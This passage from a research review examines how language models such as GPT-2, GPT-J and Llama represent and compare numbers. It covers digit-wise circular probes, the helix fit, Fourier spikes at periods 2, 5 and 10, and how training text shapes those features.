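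### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) gives the most detailed account of a size comparison, using GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a two-digit ending above 32. The researchers added up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracted those of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small's average score was 82%.

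To find the parts responsible, they replaced the start year's last two digits with 01 and passed the resulting activations along one path through the model at a time. A component that normally rules out years up to 32 then rules out only 01. They found that several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. Each neuron in the layer-10 MLP raises the probability of some years and lowers that of others. No single neuron makes the comparison, but their contributions add up to a rough cutoff at the start year. Qwen2.5's neurons combine partial comparisons in a similar way.

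The score was 73% when this circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, and −37% when the inputs were swapped. This is strong evidence that GPT-2 uses this circuit to make the comparison.

The evidence about how the model stores the number is weaker. The activations entering the MLPs lay along a curve in order of start year, but removing the directions of that curve changed the answers little. Hanna and colleagues also used LEACE to remove all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output, and the score fell only to 65%. The model could therefore still do most of the comparison without a size direction in that output.

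The circuit is also less general than its name suggests. It worked for prices and for rising lists of years, but GPT-2 also used it for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be smaller. The circuit might store a list of which years follow which.

### What a good linear fit leaves out

A linear probe can recover a number's approximate size while missing most of what the model represents about it. Mistral answered most of the four-digit sums correctly, which requires knowing every digit, whereas an estimate within 1% of 5678 could be anything from 5622 to 5734. The model must therefore have more precise information about the numbers than these probes recovered.

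Suppose that a model stored each number as

(log₁₀ *n*, cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10))

As with the helix of character counts, a linear probe could recover one coordinate of a number's representation perfectly and miss the others, which here determine the last digit. A more flexible probe might miss them too. Zhu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear ones, but they trained both kinds to predict the logarithm. The base-2 logarithms of 5678 and 5679 differ by only 0.00025, so ignoring the last digit barely increases a probe's training error.

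The choice of numbers can hide this structure as well. Of Cacioli's 26 numbers, 16 are multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on a circle with period 10. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the smooth scales fit badly, which never happened. The finding that distances are mostly logarithmic is therefore compatible with the digit-by-digit and circular representations that other researchers have found in the same kinds of model.

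## Does a model store a number digit by digit or as points on circles?

Models may represent a number exactly by storing each digit separately, or by storing the whole number as points on circles, each of which repeats after a fixed period. These two accounts overlap, because a circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes only the units digit.

### Wrong digits instead of near misses

The digit-by-digit account began with models' arithmetic mistakes. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, whereas a model that added approximate sizes would usually miss by a small amount. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four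 to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared sizes should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, since those pairs are farthest apart.

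### A circle for each digit

They then looked for the digits in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained a separate circular probe for each digit place, so reading 375 takes three probes. Each probe places its digit on a circle, with 0 at 0 degrees, 1 at 36 degrees and so on, so 9 is next to 0.

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from layer 3 onwards. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Probes trained only on numerals could also read some numbers written as words, with 69% accuracy on "zero" to "fifty" in Llama's best layer.

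The same method worked much less well in other bases, with accuracy mostly below 20%, even though a number determines its digits in those bases just as strictly as in base 10. For example, 375 is always 1044 in base 7. Base 5 did better, probably because a number's last digit in base 10 determines its last digit in base 5. The method gave the right number less than 1% of the time when it used a single circle for all 2,000 numbers, on which neighbors are only 0.18 degrees apart.

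The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral, because Mistral has a token for each digit, while Llama has one for each number up to 999. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* points out that training penalizes a model like Llama 3 for a wrong three-digit token without indicating which digit was wrong.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. Flipping the tens digit of 375 in the prompt "375 + 0 =" should give 325. At layer 3, the model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit. About half of the answers were less than one unit of the flipped digit away from the intended number, which means less than 10 away for the tens digit. Pushing the activation along a straight line towards a chosen number succeeded less than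 1% of the time. The circles therefore partly control the answer, though Levy and Geva had to multiply the change by 19 to get these results. They suggest that the model may have other copies of the number, or may have already moved some of the information elsewhere by layer 3.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) got larger effects in *Modular Arithmetic* by intervening on MLP neurons instead. For each digit place, they selected the neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity best distinguished sums with different digits there. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573. Such swaps produced exactly the intended one-digit change in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. The groups were large, together covering about 60% of the neurons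 in an average layer. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which the columns don't affect one another.

### The number 17 on four circles

On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* lies at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*, minus any full turns. The table gives the angles for 17 and two numbers that a model might confuse with it:

| Period | 17 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
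| 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 61.2° | 64.8° | 97.2° |

The circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If noise can shift a point by up to 10 degrees, that circle alone can't distinguish 17 from 15, 16, 18 or 19. On the circle with period 10, which represents the last digit, neighbors are 36 degrees apart, so the same noise can't change the 7 into another digit. Only one of the five candidates ends in 7, so the two circles together identify 17.

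The circles with periods 2 and 5 make the units digit even more reliable. The period-2 circle shows that 17 is odd, and the period-5 circle shows that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Only numbers ending in 7 meet both conditions. An error of 18 degrees makes the period-10 reading ambiguous, but the period-5 reading becomes ambiguous only at 36 degrees and the period-2 reading only at 90.

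Neighboring numbers are hard to tell apart on a straight line, as they are on a circle with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added two numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got less than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

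The period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit, since both put 7, 17 and 27 at 252 degrees. But their circle for the tens digit puts every number from 10 to 19 at 36 degrees, while the period-100 circle spreads these numbers from 36 to 68.4 degrees.

A linear probe for the tens digit could succeed on a model that has only the period-100 circle, which places each number n at 3.6n degrees. The best such probe rotates the circle back by 16.2 degrees, so 10 lands at 19.8 degrees and 19 at 52.2. Both are within 18 degrees of 36, so both round to the tens digit 1. We therefore can't tell from a tens probe's accuracy whether the model stores the digit itself or a smooth circle. The location of the probe's errors would be more informative, because noise on a smooth circle would cause most of them near the boundaries between tens, at numbers such as 19 and 20.

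### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula. They first applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360, taken after the first layer, and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spike at 2 disappeared when they included 361, because a wave with period 2 completes a whole number of cycles only over an even count. Along the main direction of variation, the activations changed almost linearly from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. They added a period of 100 because that component was strong and because people count in base 10, so this period is partly an assumption.

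The formula for the activation of a number *a* is

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

For 17, the nine entries of *B* are 17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48 and 0.88. Each column of the matrix *C* is a direction in activation space, and the formula adds up the nine directions in these amounts. With one circle, the points would form an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several circles and a shared line a generalized helix. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so that "circle" is really just two points.)

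To fit the formula, they recorded the activations at the first number in sums of the form *a* + *b*, with both numbers from 0 to 99. They reduced these activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis and used linear regression to predict those dimensions from *B*(*a*). They then converted the regression coefficients back to the model's full space to get *C*.

The researchers used patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted vector for *a*, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to *a* + *b* rose. The fitted vector contains only what the nine functions can express, so if patching it in works as well as patching in the real activation for *a*, the model needs little else for the task.

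In GPT-J, the real activation raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine principal components raised it by only 6.13, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variation. The helix, and the circles alone, also did better than these baselines in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B for most numbers of parameters.

The result held when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any set of labels. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The helix is therefore both necessary and largely sufficient for the first number's role in these sums. (They also propose that the model adds by rotating the circles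 like the hands of a clock.)

### Where the helix falls short

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on five other tasks in GPT-J. The table gives each fit's largest effect on the correct answer's logit at any layer, as a percentage of the real activation's largest effect. A value above 100% means the fit's largest effect was greater than the real activation's.

| Task | Nine principal components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
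|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

The helix did worse than the principal components on division and multiplication by 1.5, and slightly worse on solving for *x*. The activation must therefore contain information about the number that these tasks use but the nine functions don't capture.

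In every task except the last, the same words come before the number. The causal mask prevents the number's activation from depending on what follows it, so the activation is the same whether the prompt goes on to add 23 or multiply by 1.5. The differences between these tasks must come from which parts of the activation the later layers use. For division by 5, a polynomial did as well as the helix, which suggests this task relies more on the number's overall size and less on its last digit.

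All of these tests used numbers below 100. The break at 100 suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of its activation space, and the fitted helix doesn't cover them.

### Probes made of sine waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built the circles into the probe itself, which lets it cover all the numbers up to 999. They studied input embeddings in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier can't learn to recognize a number left out of its training. Their probe describes every number by a fixed set of sine and cosine waves and learns to match embeddings to these descriptions. It identified left-out numbers almost perfectly in most models and did better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy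 was zero on shuffled embeddings and random vectors.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the probe read its numbers poorly, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add accurately without clear waves in its embeddings, although it might still construct them in later layers.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* compares the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families. Out of about 500 possible frequencies, the same 63 were strongest in every model. The models agreed much less on random tokens that they share. However, the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, and the match doesn't extend to the frequencies' exact order or strength. The study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware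 limits, so it didn't include the known exception. *Convergent Evolution* attributes such shared periods partly to the contexts in which numbers appear in ordinary text.

The study also introduces a probe that learns the waves instead of using a fixed set. It converts an activation into a list of features *z* and gives each number *n* from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = Σ_j z_j · A_j · sin(ω_j · n + φ_j)

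Training sets the frequency ω, the amplitude *A* and the starting angle φ of each wave, along with the weights that produce *z*. The probe predicts the number with the highest score. Because the formula scores every number, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data.

The researchers tested probes at every layer of six models, using numbers in recipes, medical classifications, dated documents and word problems. Both this probe and the earlier one with fixed waves were more than 80% accurate in nearly all cases and more than 90% in most. The weak results came mainly from the first and last layers, where the information is spread over many more features. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on the other layers, so the representation changes little from layer to layer.

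In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on natural text. Levy and Geva used isolated numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used one fixed instruction for each task and model. The directions they found may therefore be partly specific to those prompts, even if the circular pattern is general.

### Numbers longer than one token

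Llama 3 splits 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. To use the whole number at one position, it has to combine the pieces there. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tests whether the last token's activation contains the earlier pieces. It puts numbers of two to six tokens into news articles and trains sine-wave probes for each piece. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the piece just before the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and the probe almost never recovered the piece five tokens before the last.

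The answer also depends on the probe. TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations into the tokens they seem to predict, recovered earlier pieces of a number at most about half the time, and it recovered no pieces more than two tokens back. A researcher using only this tool would conclude that the model mostly discards those pieces.

Mistral also gathers the earlier digits of a number into the token for its last digit. Levy and Geva used probes to read all the digits of numbers up to 2,000 from that token, but probes alone don't show that Mistral uses the combined number when it adds.

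Splitting a number can also lead to errors unrelated to how the model represents each piece. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, mostly from 2025, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. One common mistake was to add the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted it by three digits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 usually shifted it by one. The shifts probably correspond to whole tokens. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

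### Telling the accounts apart by their errors

The same activation can contain the line, the digits and the circles. In the helix formula, a probe can read the number's size from the first entry, its units digit from the pair with period 10, and its tens digit from the pair with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe ordinary decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

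However, if a model used a strict digit code, with a separate perpendicular direction for each of the ten units digits, a Fourier transform would show equally strong spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark list only 10, 5 and 2 of these periods for GPT-J, so the model probably doesn't represent units digits as ten unrelated categories.

The accounts also predict different mistakes. If numbers are stored along a line, noise should turn 17 into 16 or 18. If they are stored on the four circles from the table, all of the same size, 18 is 2.40 radii from 17 but 27 is only 0.62 radii away, so the most likely errors should be off by 10. In GPT-J, 46% of the wrong numerical answers to two-number sums were exactly 10 too low, and another 28% were 10 too high.

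A separate digit code would also explain these errors, since the model could get just the tens digit wrong. A failure to carry would explain them too, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence against it. If missed carries were the cause, answers that were 10 too low should come mainly from sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more, and they didn't.

Carries do seem to cause many errors in longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its activations as it wrote each digit. In the last layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit from 0 to 9, as expected just before the model chooses a digit. The activations also varied smoothly, within and between clusters, with a quantity the researchers call carry potential.

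In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding it down gives the correct carry of 1. If the potential is close to a whole number, such as 0.99 or 1.01, a little noise can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. Errors concentrated near these thresholds. A continuous quantity, like the one in the line account, can therefore produce the single-digit errors that Levy and Geva took as evidence that models store numbers digit by digit. Bie and colleagues found that most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this type. The model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

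To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14. When Feucht and colleagues patched this sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the probability of 14 rose as expected, but so did the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14. This error would be unexpected if the model stored numbers on a line, where 14 and 114 are far apart. On circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, they fall at the same point, because all these periods divide 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in questions about months because the sums are always small. A digit code with no hundreds digit would produce the same error, so this result is evidence against a line but doesn't distinguish circles from digits.

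Errors that preserve whether a digit is odd or even could more clearly distinguish storage on circles from storage digit by digit. If each digit lies on a single circle with period 10, the neighbors of 7 are 6 and 8, so noise should usually turn an odd digit into an even one. With an additional period-2 feature marking digits as odd or even, noise could change 7 to 5 or 9. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The figure was 69.5% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so a period-2 feature is a plausible but unestablished explanation for the Qwen models' errors.

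## Why do the same periods appear in so many models, and what do they prove?

The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the number embeddings of almost every language model that researchers have checked. They also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, so a Fourier spike at one of these periods is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders or last digits.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to number embeddings from transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, from recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and from two older types of word embedding, GloVe and FastText. All of these embeddings had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models they list do not include OLMo 2 32B, in whose embeddings Kadlčík and colleagues found little wave pattern. The paper's title is a biological term for unrelated species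 evolving the same trait under similar pressures, as vertebrates and cephalopods did with eyes. The shared pressure on language models is their training text, which was written by people who count in tens.

### Spikes in raw counts

People use round numbers more than others. In December 2004, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira counted the web pages containing each number up to 100,000 (*Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*). Their plot has regular peaks because numbers ending in 0 appeared on far more pages than other numbers. Multiples of 5 were also unusually common.

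Suppose that numbers ending in 0 occur four times as often as most numbers, and numbers ending in 5 twice as often. The Fourier transform of these frequencies has spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and those at 5 and 2.5 are twice as strong as the others. Real embeddings have similar spikes. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found them at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL. But frequencies like these can't be used to distinguish 13 from 17, because both are equally common.

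### A spike is not a sorted set of numbers

Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of structure. Embeddings reach the first, "spectral convergence", if their Fourier transform has a visible spike at period *T*. They reach the second, "geometric convergence", if a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder when divided by *T*. With *T* = 10, the remainder is the last digit. The researchers score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

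κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They give κ as a percentage, where 0 is chance accuracy and 100 is perfect accuracy. For last digits, a κ of 85 means the probe is right 86.5% of the time.

They prove that the first level is necessary for the second but not sufficient. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at all waves that repeat every *T* numbers. With *N* numbers in total,

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖²

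where μ_r is the average embedding of the numbers with remainder *r*, and μ is the average of all the embeddings. If the power is zero, the groups all have the same average, and a logistic regression, the type of linear probe used in the study, can do no better than chance. (The theorem extends this to every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. If half the even numbers lie at −1, the other half at 1 and all odd numbers at 0, the averages coincide, but labeling everything above 0.5 "even" is right for three quarters of the numbers.)

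The power depends only on the group averages, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately. To prove that power isn't sufficient, Fu and colleagues use embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n/10, rounded down)

The table shows some values with *A* = 1:

| Number | B = 0.01 | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 17 | 7.01 | 27 |
| 18 | 8.01 | 28 |
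| 27 | 7.02 | 47 |

With *B* = 0.01, all numbers up to 999 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 8, and nine cuts along the line sort every number correctly by last digit. With *B* = 20, the last digits alternate along the line, and nine cuts sort at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly. The power is the same because changing *B* shifts the averages of all ten groups by the same amount.

High power doesn't always produce a visible spike, though. With *B* = 20, the power at neighboring frequencies is even higher, so a plot would show a dip at period 10. A noisy coordinate is a better example of a visible spike without separable remainders. Suppose the coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 is about eleven times the background, but the best cut classifies only 54% of the numbers correctly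 as odd or even. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 numbers, so it can detect a difference too small to classify any one of them reliably.

### The same text in different architectures

To find out what makes remainders separable, Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. The table gives κ for last digits with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training:

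| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs, and the LSTM is a much older one. All three had clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did the transformer. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, although a probe could not read last digits from the LSTM.

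The difference lies in how much the embeddings vary among numbers with the same last digit. For any direction in the embedding space, one can divide the variance between the averages of the ten last-digit groups by the variance within the groups. The highest such ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four had made no difference. The LSTM has about half as many parameters outside its embeddings as the transformer, but the effect of the residual connections suggests that design matters more here than size.

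Linear separability is a strict test, so a low score doesn't always mean the information is missing. The Muon-trained transformer had a κ of 63.5 for remainders after division by 5. A number's last digit determines that remainder, so converting the last-digit probe's answers to remainders would give a κ of at least 83. The probe trained directly on remainders does worse because it has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same group, even if their representations lie far apart.

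### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and Muon but changed what the model could learn from the text. In some runs, they limited how many number tokens could interact or how many tokens of context the model received. In another, they replaced the numbers with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer fit the surrounding words. In a further run, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall.

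| Training condition | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two number tokens can interact | 53.0 |
| Context of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| No number tokens can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn by frequency | about 0 |

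The spikes were almost identical in every condition. In the last condition, the text contained no information about numbers except how common each one was, so frequency alone is enough to produce the spikes. Making the last digits separable requires more information, and the model can learn some of it from the words around a single number and more from other numbers nearby. No single source accounts for the whole score.

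The original model also learned six- and nine-digit addition faster during fine-tuning than the model trained on redrawn numbers. This suggests that separable remainders are useful, but the numbers in the second model's training data were meaningless, which may also explain why it learned more slowly.

Larger models reach the second level easily. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10. Some also had separable remainders that the decimal system doesn't explain. For division by 3, GPT-2 was at chance but Llama 3 8B scored 99.8. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly above chance, scoring 84.4. The experiments with smaller models don't explain where these additional separable remainders come from.

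### Learning remainders from addition

A model can also learn separable remainders without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition. With three-digit tokens, 123456 + 789912 has two columns. The right-hand column is 456 + 912 = 1368, so the model must write 368 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 123 + 789 + 1 = 913. Each token of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000. The models used the same vectors to read and predict number tokens, so training on addition directly affected the embeddings. After training on numbers of up to nine digits, models with either optimizer had sharp spikes and an almost perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10.

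But when every number and answer was below 1,000 and fit into one token, the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and κ stayed near chance. These sums never wrap around, so they don't require remainders. One run with AdamW suddenly learned to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training, while another never did.

These two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers, but another test compared two models on the same task, six-digit addition. The model with three-digit tokens learned the usual spikes and separable remainders, while the model with a token for most six-digit numbers learned neither. The second model had far more number tokens to learn and fewer examples of each, which may also have contributed to the difference.

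Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier with sums of numbers up to 260, which GPT-2's tokenizer handles as single tokens. When they trained GPT-2 XL on these sums from scratch, it had no periodic features. It got 94.4% right, and its errors were often off by one, while a version first trained on ordinary text got 99.7% right. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but when they gave it a pretrained model's embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Something in the pretrained embeddings clearly helps with addition, although they contain more than periodic features.

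To test whether the periods come from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Divisors with separable remainders |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The first two results are good evidence that the base determines the periods. Fu and colleagues explain the third with the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last decimal digit, so a model can solve two small problems separately and combine the answers. Remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine the last digit in base 15 in the same way. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so no two smaller factors of it work this way.

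This explanation is plausible but rests on a single failed case, base 16. Each answer token in base 16 is also a remainder, and whether a sum is odd or even still depends only on whether the two numbers are odd or even. If remainder problems were enough to produce separable remainders, base 16 should have produced them too. Testing other bases with only one distinct prime factor, such as 9, would show whether the prime factors are the reason.

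### Circles from words that occur together

The experiments with altered text show that separable remainders depend on which words and numbers occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such patterns can put words on a circle. They start from word2vec and similar methods, which choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to

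M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here *P_ij* is how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P_i* and *P_j* are their separate frequencies. *M* is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance.

For two months, *M* depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February occur together about as often as November and December. Suppose that *M* is exactly cos(30° × (*i* − *j*)) for months *i* and *j*. Placing month *i* at the point (cos 30°*i*, sin 30°*i*) then gives the right dot products, because

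cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

The months therefore lie on a circle, although nothing in the method refers to one. Karkada and colleagues prove this for any repeating sequence in which *M* depends only on distance. In general, *M* is a sum of several waves, and each adds a circle whose radius depends on the wave's strength.

Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. The slowest waves are the strongest and give the curve its overall shape, and faster ones add ripples like those in Claude's character count. The predicted shapes closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years.

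Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries. For example, they counted which major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. The counts change little if both chords move up by the same interval. The theory predicts from this symmetry, and a similar one between major and minor chords, that the embeddings will contain the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

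When Karkada and colleagues set *M* to zero for every pair of months and computed the embeddings again, the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

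Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states, but didn't test for the periods 2, 5 and 10. Their theory can't explain spikes that come from frequency alone, because *M* corrects for how common each word is. It could explain separable last digits if numbers ten apart, such as 20 and 30, occur together or in similar contexts more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. However, word2vec, which learns only from pairs of words, had a κ of 29.3 for last digits when Fu and colleagues trained it on their 10 billion tokens, compared with 85.4 for the transformer. This difference suggests that pairs of words account for only part of what a language model learns about numbers.

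### Which earlier findings still hold

Fu and colleagues argue that several studies were wrong to conclude from Fourier spectra that models had learned remainders. They name two, the one by Zhou and colleagues and *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which examines small networks trained on addition modulo 113. Spectra alone don't support that conclusion, but both studies also include ablations. Removing the main frequencies from the small networks' outputs made the networks perform worse than chance, and removing all the other frequencies improved their performance. Zhou and colleagues' model also lost most of its accuracy when they filtered out its fast waves. If the spikes in the spectra only reflected how common each number is, removing them would not have had these effects.

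The small networks also used different frequencies depending on their random starting weights. Language models share the periods 2, 5 and 10 because they learn from text that uses decimal numbers, so the shared periods don't show that only those periods suit addition.

The objection also doesn't affect Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching of the helix, which changed GPT-J's answers, or Levy and Geva's circular probes, which read digits from numbers the probes weren't trained on. It matters more for comparisons of spectra between models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, reports that different families of models develop equivalent wave patterns for numbers, and that their number representations are broadly interchangeable. Some of the similarity in the wave patterns could arise because the models learned how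 common each number is, although the sine-wave probes of Kadlčík and colleagues provide separate evidence that the embeddings identify individual numbers.

Separable remainders are stronger evidence than spikes, but they still show only that a probe can read the information. A model may not use a circle, even a clear one, for the calculation that the circle seems suited to. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, which would be convenient for working out "six months after August". But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of answer months at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25, after Llama had already combined the month and the number at layer 18.

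## How do models compute with these representations when they add?

Small transformers trained only on addition add using circular representations of numbers, and researchers have traced most of their method. Pretrained language models seem to do something similar with decimal numbers, although accounts differ on how organized the process is. Llama 3.1 8B uses its decimal circles to answer questions about months, even though it has a separate circle for months.

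### Rotation in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these pairs, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

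The network's embedding places each number *a* on several circles, at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and each circle has its own whole number *k*. The attention and MLP parts then combine two numbers according to these identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

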